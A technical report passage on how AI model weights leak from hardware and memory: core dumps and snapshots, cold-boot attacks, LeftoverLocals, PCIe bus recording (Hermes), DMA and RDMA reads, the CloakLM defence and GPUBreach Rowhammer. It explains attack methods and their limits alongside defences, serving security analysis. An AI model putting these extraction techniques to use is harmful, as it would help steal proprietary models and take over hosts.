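Whether encryption protects these files depends on how the operator encrypted the original. Whole-drive encryption covers everything on the drive, including any dump the kernel writes there. File-level encryption such as fscrypt covers only the directories the operator chose, and client-side encryption covers only the checkpoint in storage. None of these stays with a dump that an engineer copies to another machine, because the host decrypts the file as it reads it.

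| Copy | Size for the 1 TB example | Usual destination | Protection from the original encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core dump | Almost nothing to 125 GB of weights per process | Local drive or crash server | Only on the same encrypted drive |
| Complete kernel dump | All of host RAM, over 1 TB | Local drive or dump server | Only on the same encrypted drive |
| Swap | Up to the size of the swap area | Local drive | Only if whole-drive encryption includes swap |
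| Hibernation file | Up to the RAM in use | Local drive | Only if whole-drive encryption includes it |
| Virtual machine snapshot | The machine's RAM, possibly over 1 TB | Provider's storage | None, unless the provider encrypts it separately |
| Live migration | The same as a snapshot | Another host's RAM | None, unless the provider encrypts the connection |
| Process checkpoint with GPU memory | Over 1 TB | Local drive or shared storage | Only on the same encrypted drive |

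### Rebuilding a model from a memory image

An ordinary dump is a long series of bytes with no list of which belong to the model. Two studies in digital forensics, the examination of computers for evidence, have shown that software can find the model anyway. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a program to help investigators examine a model that might have caused, for example, a self-driving car crash. The program starts with the Python objects in host RAM that describe the model, follows them to each tensor, and uses the tensor's recorded shape to work out where it begins and ends in GPU memory.

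The program recovered all 30 models it was tested on with 100 percent accuracy. The largest had about 94 million weights, less than one ten-thousandth as many as the example model. The program needed images of both host RAM and GPU memory, because GPU memory alone doesn't show where one tensor stops and the next starts. Someone who stole only a dump of HBM would have to find these boundaries another way.

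Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (*Achieving Zen*, 2026) went further and recovered a model's weights and also the code needed to run it. They tested this on 21 models, including Llama 3. Encrypting the model file did not prevent recovery, since the program reads the model after the system has decrypted it. They assume that the hardware doesn't encrypt memory and that the model uses a common framework such as PyTorch.

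### Defenses and what they cost

A program can mark parts of its memory so that Linux leaves them out of core dumps. Engineers can usually diagnose a crash without the weights, using the list of functions that were running and a few small variables, unless the bug has damaged the weights themselves. But every library that copies the weights has to mark its copy too. The mark also has no effect on a virtual machine snapshot or a CRIU checkpoint, which has to include the weights for the program to resume.

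Turning core dumps off is more reliable but makes some bugs much harder to find. Hardware failures accounted for 78 percent of the interruptions in the Llama 3.1 training run, and engineers can often identify those from the machine's error logs. The other interruptions numbered about 90 in 54 days. Some may have been software bugs that are hard to reproduce, for which a dump may be the only evidence.

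Encrypting dumps preserves the evidence in them. In a 2023 talk, *Protecting Sensitive Data in Container Checkpoints*, Reber, Stoyanov and Armour proposed building encryption into CRIU. Their proposal used asymmetric encryption, which uses one key to encrypt and a different one to decrypt. A host would hold only the encrypting key, so an intruder there could not read older dumps. Engineers would use the decrypting key on a separate, protected machine.

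Encrypting checkpoints can take extra storage and time, as Stoyanov, Reber and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Efficient End-to-End Encryption for Container Checkpointing Systems*. Normally, a storage system can keep one copy of data that appears in several checkpoints, and a checkpointing tool can save only what has changed since the last checkpoint. Conventional encryption prevents both. If 100 hosts each saved the 1 TB example, a system that removed duplicates could store the weights in roughly 1 TB, whereas separately encrypted files would take 100 TB. The team designed CRIUsec to encrypt checkpoints more efficiently.

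Companies can also control where dumps go. Microsoft now prohibits staff from taking them out of the production environment, so engineers have to debug more slowly, inside a network that blocks many of their usual tools. Deleting dumps after a few days limits how many an intruder can find, although engineers may still need a deleted dump to investigate a bug. Companies should keep the records of who copied each dump much longer, since Microsoft lacked old logs and could not confirm or rule out its theory of the theft.

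Scanning is a useful second check, but software that looks for passwords and keys would not recognize weights. The model's owner could instead search for exact copies of its own tensors or flag any unexpectedly large file. An intruder could defeat the search by compressing or encrypting the data, and the size check by splitting it into small files.

For fast-start snapshots, an operator could remove the weights from GPU memory before saving the program and load them from the encrypted checkpoint after restoring it. How much time this adds to startup depends on the serving program. *Breaking the Ice* found that loading was a small part of startup in vLLM, so a snapshot without the weights would keep most of its benefit there. In the program that Yoshimura and colleagues tested, such a snapshot would save very little time because loading took up nearly all of startup.

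## Data left in memory after power-off or after a job: cold boot and LeftoverLocals

Dumps and snapshots are files that an operator can find and delete, but data also remains in memory chips for a while after the computer has finished with it. Host RAM can hold its contents for seconds or minutes after the power goes off. Some GPUs have left one program's data where the next program could read it.

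### Why memory keeps data without power

Host RAM and HBM are both DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the hardware normally refreshes every cell at least once every 32 or 64 milliseconds. This interval is short enough for even the weakest cells. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) explains that most cells hold their data for much longer.

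Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008), in *Lest We Remember*, measured how long data stays in memory once refreshing stops. They filled the memory of six computers, built between 1999 and 2007, with a known pattern, stopped refreshing it and later counted the wrong bits. At normal operating temperatures, the machines took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to lose all the data.

Charge leaks more slowly from a cold chip. Before cutting the power, the team cooled the memory to −50 °C with liquid sprayed from an upside-down can of compressed-air duster. The table shows the share of wrong bits. In fully decayed memory, half the bits match the original by chance, so 50 percent means none of the original data is left.

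| Memory | Time without power | Wrong bits, not cooled | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDRAM, 1999 | 60 seconds | 41% | none |
| SDRAM, 1999 | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| DDR, 2001 | 6 minutes | 50% | none |
| DDR, 2001 | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| DDR, 2003 | 2 minutes | 41% | 0.00105% |
| DDR, 2003 | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| DDR2, 2006 | 40 seconds | 50% | 0.025% |
| DDR2, 2006 | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

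They also kept a cooled module in liquid nitrogen for an hour, after which only 0.17 percent of its bits were wrong.

The simplest attack is to restart the computer into a tiny program that copies RAM to a USB drive or over the network. Decay stops once power returns and the computer resumes refreshing the memory, so the copying doesn't have to be fast. The team copied 1 GB over a network in about 30 seconds. At that speed, 1 TB would take about eight hours.

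The team found that an attacker couldn't recover data by restarting computers with error-correcting memory, mainly servers and high-end desktops, because these overwrote their memory at startup and offered no way to turn this off. The attacker would instead have to cool the memory modules, pull them out and read them in a machine that doesn't overwrite them. *CODIC* (2021) proposes memory chips that erase themselves row by row whenever the power comes on, which would work even in the attacker's machine.

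### DDR4, DDR5 and HBM

Newer processors scramble the data they write to RAM by combining it with a pseudorandom pattern. This improves the electrical signals and hides the contents, but the pattern repeats, so an attacker can work it out from areas of memory that contain only zeros. *Dataplant* (2019) notes that researchers have shown scrambling to be insecure against cold boot attacks. The main study for DDR4, *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017, cited in *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips*, 2024), showed that an attacker could extract AES keys despite Intel's scrambling.

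There seem to be no published DDR5 error rates comparable to those in the table. Halderman and colleagues found that denser chips generally lost data faster, which suggests an attacker would have less time. But they pointed out that manufacturers want chips to hold data longer, because refreshing uses power. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, still treats cold boot as a concern for modern systems. Full memory encryption, which many server processors offer, would leave the attacker with ciphertext.

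An attacker can't move HBM to another machine in the same way, because it is part of the GPU package. Detaching the chips would normally require heat, which makes them lose their data faster.

An attacker could still restart the machine. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can be enough for a cold boot attack on a much smaller device, a cheap single-board computer called a Raspberry Pi, without removing its memory. For HBM, the attacker's software would have to read the GPU's memory before the GPU or its driver overwrote it. Data-center GPUs use error correction on HBM, so they probably overwrite it at startup, as the servers in the 2008 study did with their RAM. Neither team tested a data-center GPU.

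### Recovering a model from a frozen computer

In Won and colleagues' experiment, the Raspberry Pi sent image-recognition models to a small Intel accelerator. The model files were encrypted on the Pi's memory card, but Intel's software had to decrypt them in the Pi's RAM before sending them on. The team cooled the RAM to −30 °C with an air duster, replaced the memory card with their own and restarted the Pi. Their equipment cost less than $10.

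The attack recovered the model's structure every time, with about 0.04 percent of the weights wrong. The recovered copies of six small models lost at most 0.5 percent of their accuracy. The paper also reports bit error rates that imply about a tenth as many wrong weights, and it doesn't explain the difference.

The team recovered 99.96 percent of the data at −30 °C, 99 percent at −20 °C and only 62 percent at −10 °C. Repeating the attack did not help much, because errors often hit the same bits each time, so a majority vote could not correct them.

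### Stealing the key or the weights

Even one wrong bit makes an encryption key useless. If a tenth of the ones in a 256-bit key had decayed to zeros, an attacker would have more than 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) likely corrections to try.

Halderman and colleagues corrected decayed key bits using data that encryption programs compute from the key and keep in memory to save time. The older cipher DES derives 16 subkeys from each key, and every bit of the key appears in about 14 of them. If a few copies of a bit have decayed, the others still hold its original value.

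AES applies fixed rules to expand a 128-bit key into a 176-byte key schedule. The team's program corrected a few bytes at a time, then looked for a complete key whose schedule closely matched the damaged one. It could rebuild nearly any 128-bit key within seconds when 10 percent of the bits had decayed. The program also used the rules to find keys in a memory image, since little other data follows them.

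The team used these methods to unlock drives encrypted with several common products, including Microsoft's BitLocker, Apple's FileVault and dm-crypt, which is built into Linux. On a laptop with 2 GB of RAM, the attack on BitLocker took about 25 minutes. In the tests of FileVault and dm-crypt, the team recovered the AES keys without errors.

Weights have no such schedule to check against, but a model can tolerate some wrong weights. But the attacker would have to keep much more memory cold. If the host in the 1 TB example uses 64 GB modules, the page cache would fill 16 of them.

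If a server keeps the encrypted checkpoint on a local drive, the key is therefore a better target than the weights in RAM. A thief who takes the drive and recovers its key gets a perfect copy of the model. The operator can't simply delete the key after loading, because the kernel needs it while the drive is in use. If the server loads weights only from remote storage and deletes the key afterward, the thief may be able to get only the copy in RAM.

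### How much damage a stolen model can take

Suppose that 1 percent of the bits in a copy are wrong, at random. Half precision, a common format for weights, uses 16 bits: one for the sign *s*, five for the exponent *e* and ten for the fraction *f*. For ordinary values, the number is

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

The chance that at least one of the five exponent bits is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. Errors in these bits matter most because they multiply or divide the weight. For example, a weight of 0.0156 (2⁻⁶) has the exponent bits 01001. An error in the first bit changes the weight to 1,024, one in the third changes it to 0.25, and one in the last only halves it.

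The following figures are estimated, not measured. Trained weights are almost always smaller than 2, so the first exponent bit is normally 0, and about one weight in 100 would become 65,536 times too large. In a sum of 4,096 weighted inputs, about 41 weights would have this error. If the weights are similar in size and the inputs are unrelated, those 41 terms would add up to roughly 6,500 times the correct result, and the model would produce nonsense.

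These largest errors are also the easiest to repair, because the attacker can set the first exponent bit back to 0 in almost every weight. Other errors would be harder to find. For example, a weight with the wrong sign looks like any other weight. If 1 percent of the signs were wrong, they alone would add noise about a fifth as large as the correct output in each layer. The model might still run with this much noise, but probably much worse than the original.

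Won and colleagues ran a similar test on their small models, with error rates of 1 percent for ones turning into zeros and 0.1 percent for zeros turning into ones. Accuracy fell by as much as 70 percent.

They then repaired the models with knowledge distillation, training each damaged copy to imitate the original's answers on images that had not been in the original's training data. With 10,000 such images, the models came within 3 to 8 percent of their original accuracy on the harder of two tasks. Models trained from scratch on a tenth of the original data did much worse.

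This kind of repair requires continued access to the original model. A thief could pay for access to a commercial model, but the company might limit how much information each answer reveals or notice the unusual requests. Training a model with a trillion weights would also take many GPUs, even if the thief started from a damaged copy.

A careful attack can have an error rate well below 1 percent. Halderman and colleagues measured 0.00105 percent on a cooled module after two minutes, and at that rate only about one half-precision weight in 19,000 would have a wrong exponent bit. Won and colleagues' models still worked with more damage than that, so a copy made this way would probably be usable once the attacker had fixed the first exponent bits.

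### LeftoverLocals

A cold boot attack requires physical access to the machine. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw that an attacker could exploit with only permission to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) explains that some GPUs did not clear their local memory after a program had used it.

Local memory is a small, fast area on the GPU chip where programs keep values they need repeatedly, including pieces of the weights. Each group of processing cores has its own, typically 16 to 64 KB. On the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card, local memory totals about 5 MB. A GPU program can reserve local memory without writing to it first, and on affected GPUs it could then read whatever the previous program had left there.

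Trail of Bits tested 11 devices and found LeftoverLocals on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but found no leak on two Intel GPUs. Google later found the flaw on some GPUs from Imagination. Arm and NVIDIA said their devices were not affected.

The attack collected about 5.5 MB each time it ran on the Radeon card. For a language model with 7 billion weights, this added up to about 181 MB per query. The researchers used the data to reconstruct the model's answers to another user.

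1. They collected fragments of the weights, about 80 MB per query. This was enough to work out which public model the victim was using, so they could download the complete weights.
2. They collected the input to the model's last layer, which takes up only about 4 KB and fits in local memory. Multiplying it by the downloaded weights gave them the next word of the answer.

The reconstructed text had some repeated, missing or wrong words but was easy to understand. The researchers had replaced one of the serving program's calculations with a more efficient version that kept the whole input in local memory. This form of the attack would not have worked on the unmodified program.

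The researchers did not recover a complete set of weights. The model took up at least 4.4 GB at about 5 bits per weight, so 80 MB was less than 2 percent of it. Listening for longer might not reveal much more, because each layer would tend to leave the same pieces behind every time. An attacker targeting a secret model would also have no public copy to fill in the rest.

The attack worked between users of the same Linux server, including users in separate containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers probably did not let customers share a GPU this way, but could not confirm it.

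### Fixes and clearing between customers

Apple fixed LeftoverLocals in its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 was still affected when Trail of Bits retested it in January 2024. Qualcomm released a firmware update for some devices, and Imagination fixed its driver.

AMD took longer, and began releasing updates in May 2024, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*. The updates add a mode that stops different programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the GPU's registers between programs. The mode is off by default because it can slow the GPU down, so an administrator has to turn it on. AMD released the update that protects virtual machines from each other on the MI210, a data-center GPU, in June 2025, 17 months after the disclosure.

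The timing of the clearing also matters. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes an AMD driver that already cleared local memory, but did so in a separate program that ran after the original one. Another user's program could run between the two and read the data. Sorensen and Khlaaf conclude that the GPU must clear the memory as part of the original program's run.

AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* describes a later flaw that let a program read data another program had left in global memory, the main GPU memory that holds the complete weights. AMD fixed its Linux driver and says its Instinct data-center cards were not affected. AMD (2026) lists a similar flaw from May 2026, in which GPU firmware does not properly clean up shared registers.

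NVIDIA's record is better, but Sorensen and Khlaaf cite earlier studies in which its GPUs leaked memory between programs, including between virtual machines. Their own test of an NVIDIA desktop card found only zeros in local memory. The test did not cover HBM or what happens when a cloud provider reassigns a GPU from one customer to another.

Clearing memory at that point would take a provider very little time. At the speeds given earlier for NVIDIA's system, overwriting the 125 GB of weights on one GPU would take about 16 milliseconds, and overwriting 1 TB of host RAM would take about two seconds. A customer could also overwrite the weights before giving up the machine, but the overwrite would not happen if the serving program crashed first.

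## Copying weights over the PCIe bus: the Hermes attack

An attacker can also copy the weights while they travel from host RAM to the GPU. The weights normally cross the PCIe bus in plaintext, and companies sell equipment that records everything on the bus, which hardware engineers use to find faults.

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) rebuilt three complete image classifiers from recorded PCIe traffic. They presented the attack at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021. The attack applies to companies that sell a device, such as a surveillance system, with a private model inside to customers who pay a license fee. The seller can encrypt the disk and run the CPU's part of the work in a trusted execution environment, which keeps out the host's own software. But a customer who wants to stop paying the fee can open the case and record the traffic between the CPU and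 GPU.

### Rebuilding a model from bus traffic

PCIe carries data in packets. When the GPU needs data from host RAM, it sends a request with an address and a tag, and the reply carries the data with the same tag. The Hermes attack used a commercial protocol analyzer, the Teledyne LeCroy Summit T3-16, connected between the host and the GPU. The analyzer records the packets without changing them, so the model runs as usual.

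Most of the traffic is useless to the attacker. When a small model classified one image of a handwritten digit, the analyzer collected more than a million packets, and only about 20,000 mattered. NVIDIA also doesn't document the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. The team therefore worked out which commands copy data and which start a GPU program by running models they already knew and comparing the traffic with the output of NVIDIA's profiling tools. Each type of layer uses its own GPU programs, so they could make a table that links programs to layer types.

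With this table, they could rebuild an unknown model from the traffic of a single image:

1. They used the tags to put the packets in order, since replies can arrive out of sequence.
2. They kept only the commands that copy data or start a program.
3. They worked out how the layers connect. Each start command contains the addresses where the program reads its input and writes its output, so a layer that reads what another wrote must come after it.
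4. They traced each layer's weights backward, from the address the program used to the transfer that brought the weights from host RAM.

The commands for very large transfers did not include the amount of data, so the team calculated it from the layer's shape. A convolution layer, which slides small filters over an image, has this many weights (leaving out a few added constants):

$$N = m_w \times m_h \times c_{in} \times c_{out}$$

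Here *m* is the width and height of a filter, and *c* is the number of input and output channels. A layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 73,728 weights.

The team tested the attack on three NVIDIA consumer cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. The copied models were as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy of the original and all three copies | Time to rebuild |
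|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5 to 11 minutes |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 11 to 17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 (photographs) | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6 to 10 minutes |

Equal accuracy is weaker evidence of an exact copy than a byte-by-byte comparison, which the team doesn't report. But the bus carries the exact weight values, so an error-free recording should reproduce them. The rebuilt models lacked only the dropout layers, which have no effect after training.

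### What has changed since Hermes

The 1 TB example has about 67,000 times as many weights as the largest model in the table. The analyzer had 8 GB of memory, half for each direction, and could not record even a 500 MB version of VGG16 being loaded, because so much of the traffic is commands and other overhead. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues suggested using a newer analyzer with 64 GB, or recording different parts of the model over several runs. Even if all 64 GB could hold weights, the attacker would have to record at least two loads to get the 125 GB on one of the example host's eight GPUs. Someone who controls the building could do this, but a visitor with a few minutes beside the server could not.

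The Hermes tests used third-generation PCIe. The fifth generation is about four times as fast, so an attacker needs a faster analyzer. In systems such as NVIDIA's GB300, the CPU and GPU share a board and communicate over a link other than PCIe, which leaves no slot for a standard PCIe analyzer.

The structure of a large language model may be harder to infer from bus traffic. Jain and colleagues point out that modern serving programs record the sequence of GPU programs once and then replay it, so later commands reveal little about the order of the layers. An analyzer attached from the start would presumably capture the first pass too. The attacker also has less structure to discover, because language models mostly repeat the same kind of block dozens of times.

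Encrypting the PCIe traffic would stop the attack, but Zhu, Cheng and colleagues noted that ordinary GPUs lacked the hardware for it. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode now provides this encryption, but Jain and colleagues write that most serving still runs without the mode, and cite studies reporting that it adds roughly 10 to 20 percent latency. There seems to be no published case of anyone recording a large language model from the bus, but the main obstacles on an unencrypted PCIe system are equipment and access.

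### Devices that read host memory

A malicious device on the PCIe bus can send its own read requests to host RAM instead of waiting for the weights to cross the bus. According to *Thunderhammer* (2025), a study of attacks from PCIe devices, a malicious or compromised device with DMA could reach all physical memory. The device could be an added card, a network card with altered firmware, or the server's remote-maintenance controller, which often connects to the same bus. *Memory Under Siege* describes existing tools that copy a computer's entire memory over PCIe. These tools need no account on the host and could read the weights in the page cache.

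The IOMMU limits this by giving each device its own page tables. The operating system adds entries only for the buffers the device needs, and the hardware blocks requests for anything else. A compromised network card could then read the incoming download but not the decrypted copy elsewhere in RAM. If the CPU handles TLS, the download is still encrypted when the card reads it. The GPU's transfer buffers contain plaintext weights, since the GPU has to read them.

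Researchers have found several ways for this protection to fail:

- **Firmware that never turns it on.** In December 2025, CERT/CC (2025), which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, listed motherboards whose firmware may not set up the IOMMU correctly. According to TechRadar's *Motherboards from Gigabyte, MSI, ASUS, ASRock at risk from new UEFI flaw*, the firmware reports that the protection is on when it is not. Paganini (2025), in *ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE, MSI Boards vulnerable to pre-boot memory attacks*, explains that a device can exploit this early in startup. The weights are not yet in RAM at that point, but the device could alter the operating system as it loads and read them later.
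- **Memory shared with the device.** An attack called Thunderclap used the buffers that the operating system legitimately shares with a device. As *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) describes it, a malicious peripheral could use these buffers and its exchanges with the kernel to extract data and take control. The IOMMU also works on whole pages, usually 4 KB, so a small buffer can share its page with unrelated data.
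- **Addresses the IOMMU does not check.** Some devices store address translations themselves to save time. *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment* (2025) notes that AMD's IOMMU accepts the resulting addresses after checking only that the device has permission to store translations. A compromised device with that permission could therefore claim that any address was already translated.

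A correctly configured IOMMU also lets the device access its permitted buffers. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts the GPU driver through these buffers.

The IOMMU doesn't protect a cloud customer from the provider either, because the hypervisor decides which memory each device can reach, so confidential virtual machines need an extra check. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that on AMD processors the IOMMU blocks devices from a confidential virtual machine's private memory even if the hypervisor directs them there. Data for an ordinary device has to pass through shared buffers outside the private memory.

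### Reading weights over the cluster network

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read or write the memory of another server without involving that server's CPU. AI clusters use it to move data between GPUs in different servers, and with the right drivers the card can read HBM directly. A program registers a region of memory with its card and receives a key. If the program allowed remote reads, another machine that has a connection to the card and presents the key can then read the region.

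The IOMMU does not stop such a read because the operating system has given the card access to that memory. File permissions don't apply, and the host's CPU isn't involved in the transfer, so the transfer may not appear in the host's logs. A card with a 400 gigabit per second connection could in theory copy the 125 GB on one of the example host's GPUs in 2.5 seconds. The security of the weights therefore depends on the keys and the separation between customers on the network.

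Jain and colleagues warn that another customer could reach weights this way if the operator separates the network badly. They cite ReDMArk, a 2021 study of ways around RDMA's security mechanisms, but do not test the attack. They also cite ReDMArk for the claim that another customer's GPU could read weights over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, although that study is about network cards. Their claim that the operator has to encrypt traffic between racks separately is better supported, because NVIDIA's confidential computing covers PCIe and the NVLink connections inside one protected group of GPUs, but not the network between racks.

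An attacker who can only measure delays learns much less. *Invisible Probe* (2021) showed that an attacker can use an RDMA card that shares a PCIe switch with a GPU to identify which machine-learning model the GPU is running, but the attack does not recover the weights.

### CloakLM: scattering the weights

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is a software defense for operators that don't use confidential computing or want additional protection. It leaves the weights unencrypted but is meant to make a stolen copy hard to put in order. It adds about 300 lines of code to PyTorch and vLLM and works in three ways.

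First, it fills the PCIe link with meaningless transfers. This slows down anyone copying GPU memory over the same link and mixes the real traffic with noise. Second, it loads the layers in a random order, so their positions in the GPU's virtual memory no longer reveal their order. Third, it moves the 2 MB physical pages that hold the weights to random places in GPU memory, and can repeat this while the model runs. The GPU's page tables track the pages, so the moves are invisible to the serving program.

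Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S cards with three language models of 8, 14 and 30 billion weights.

| Measure | Cost | Effect on extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the PCIe link | 9.1, 16.1 and 35.5 seconds of extra loading time for the three models | Copying 48 GB took more than 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds |
| Shuffling the layers | Negligible | In a simulated Hermes attack, a small classifier's copy fell from about 90% accuracy to about 50% |
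| Moving the pages | 1.6 to 3 seconds per shuffle | Rebuilding failed even for 64 MB of weights, against 11 GB in eight hours without CloakLM |

Response times did not measurably change as long as CloakLM moved the pages at most about once every 1,000 passes through the model. The added loading time could matter more. Jain and colleagues put it at about 1.1 seconds per GB, which matches their measurements if each weight takes one byte. At that rate, the 1 TB example would take about 18 minutes longer to load, unless its eight GPUs could load in parallel.

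The slower copying gives little protection to a model that stays in memory for weeks, because an attacker would need only about 20 minutes to copy the 125 GB on one GPU. A bus analyzer would still record every real packet, although the extra traffic would fill its memory sooner.

CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and GPU driver are trustworthy. Jain and colleagues accept that an attacker who controls them could defeat it, and describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The assumption excludes much of the danger from copying GPU memory, because the TunnelS tool they used for that test is a modified driver on the GPU's own host. It leaves mainly attackers who record the bus or reach GPU memory from another device.

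### Would a hidden layout stop an informed attacker?

Jain and colleagues rebuilt models by trial and error, which quickly becomes impractical when the pages are scattered. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. But an attacker who knows how CloakLM works would look for information about the order instead of guessing.

A complete copy of GPU memory contains that information in its page tables, which Zhang and colleagues found in their copy. The entries for 125 GB in 2 MB pages take up only about 1 MB. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read these mappings, but anyone with a complete copy of the memory has them. If CloakLM moved the pages during the copying, the attacker could miss some and get others twice, and would have to copy the memory again or match the pieces by their contents.

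The page tables would restore each layer but leave the layers in random order. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved a small version of this problem, a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street. Someone had separated a network of 48 blocks into its layers and shuffled them, which left about 10¹²² possible arrangements. Each block had an input matrix and an output matrix, and training had left a recognizable pattern in the product of the two. Park gave each possible pair a score:

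$$d = \frac{|\mathrm{tr}(W_{out}W_{in})|}{\lVert W_{out}W_{in}\rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the absolute value of the sum of the product's diagonal entries, and the denominator measures the size of the whole product. Every correct pair scored at least 1.76, and no wrong pair scored above 0.58. Finding all the pairs took 2,304 comparisons.

Park then sorted the blocks by the size of their output matrices and swapped neighbors whenever this brought the network's answers closer to the original's. After 72 swaps the order was correct. The network had only about 450,000 weights, and Park had complete layers and 10,000 of the original network's answers to check against. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large language model, but Park's result shows that trained weights can reveal their order, and that the number of possible arrangements is a poor measure of how hard they are to sort.

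An attacker's task would be easier if the model were a modified version of a public one. *GPUBreach* matched copied weights to the right model family using only simple statistics, such as the mean and spread of each layer's weights. Modified versions of Llama 2 had similarity scores of about 0.99 with the original and at most 0.29 with other families. Retraining often changes most weights only slightly, so an attacker could probably work out where many scattered pages belong by comparing them with the public model.

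Jain and colleagues write that Hermes relies on layers arriving in order and in unbroken blocks, but the original attack followed addresses from one command to the next and coped with data split across separate parts of memory. Shuffling changes the addresses, but the commands still have to use the new ones, so someone recording the bus can still see them. Jain and colleagues simulated the packets from the order, size and timing of transfers instead of recording a real bus, so the classifier's fall to 50 percent accuracy is weak evidence that the defence works against the original attack. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues had already concluded that obfuscation could make the attack harder but not prevent it.

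A hidden layout would therefore probably fail against an informed attacker with all the raw bytes. Jain and colleagues aimed to make rebuilding a model cost more than training one, but tested CloakLM only against eight hours of guessing. CloakLM could still hinder an attacker with an incomplete copy, such as one without the page tables and the start of the bus traffic. Moving the pages takes only a few seconds, so an operator that can't encrypt the bus loses little by adding CloakLM.

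## One GPU user reading another's weights: GPUBreach

LeftoverLocals gave one GPU user fragments of another user's data. *GPUBreach*, a paper by University of Toronto researchers for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes a program with no special privileges that gained access to all of the GPU's memory, including another user's model weights, and then took over the host.

### Rowhammer

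A memory chip arranges its cells in rows. To read one value, the chip has to activate the whole row, and each activation makes the cells in neighboring rows lose a little charge. Regular refreshes normally restore the charge before it causes errors. But if a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighboring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. This is called Rowhammer. Memory permissions don't prevent it because the program never accesses the row it damages.

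Researchers discovered Rowhammer in the main memory of ordinary computers more than a decade ago. Manufacturers responded with chips that look for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors early. Attackers get around this by also reading decoy rows, so that the defense misses the rows used in the attack.

*GPUHammer* (2025), also from Toronto, presented the first successful attack on a separate graphics card. The attack caused eight bit flips in four banks (sections of a memory chip) of an NVIDIA RTX A6000. According to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, one flip cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. The attack could ruin someone else's weights, but it didn't let the attacker read them.

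### From one flipped bit to all of GPU memory

The GPU keeps its page tables in the same memory as users' data, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them too. If an attacker changes an entry in their own page table, one of their virtual addresses maps to a different physical address.

Each entry contains the number of a physical page, starting at bit 8 and counted in units of 4 KB. Flipping bit *b* of the entry therefore moves the address by

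$$\text{distance} = 2^{\,b-8} \times 4\ \text{KB}$$

For example, a flip in bit 20 moves it by 2¹² × 4 KB, or 16 MB.

Changing the address at random is of little use, since the new address might belong to an empty page. The Toronto team made the new address point to another part of the attacker's own page tables. The attacking program could then edit those tables like ordinary data and point its addresses at any location in GPU memory, including other users' pages, which the GPU then treated as the attacker's own.

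### What the attacker needs

The team demonstrated the attack on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. Its error correction (ECC) was off. The attacker and the victim must share a physical GPU, either taking turns or running at the same time through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. Some cloud operators share GPUs this way between customers' containers.

The attacker also has to find weak memory cells in advance. The team searched six banks, taking about three and a half hours on each, and found 34 bit flips, nine of them in useful positions. With a suitable cell, the attack took 17 seconds on average. Weak cells differ from card to card, so the attacker has to search the victim's GPU. That is easy on a shared office workstation but harder in a cloud that assigns customers a different card each time.

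Turning on ECC would have stopped this attack, but the team found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### Reading weights and taking over the host

The team first used the attack to steal encryption keys from another program. Each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack recovered 44 of 1,000 keys. Weights stay there far longer, so they are much easier to steal.

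In the test on weights, the victim ran language models from four families, each model taking up about 16 GB. Copying the memory took about a minute and a half, and another 15 minutes of analysis identified the model's family. The team reports similarity above 0.99 within every family, but its results include a modified Gemma model at 0.97. Mistral models scored 0.94 against Llama 2, so the method separated those two families by a fairly small margin.

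The team did not try to rebuild a working model from the copied data, though this would probably be possible because the attacker can also read the page tables. To copy a whole model, the attack would need to reach every GPU that holds part of it. The 1 TB example would fill at least 21 A6000 cards, and operators would normally run it on GPUs with HBM instead. The demonstrated attack is therefore a greater threat to smaller models on workstation cards.

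The last step was to gain a root shell, a command line with administrator rights, on the host. A GPU's page tables can also point to host RAM, so an attacker who controls them can make the GPU read and write there by DMA. The IOMMU limited the GPU to buffers that the driver shares with it. But the driver trusted the messages in those buffers, including a number that set how much data to copy. When the team made this number too large, the driver copied past the end of a buffer and overwrote its own memory. The team used this overwrite to give its program root access.

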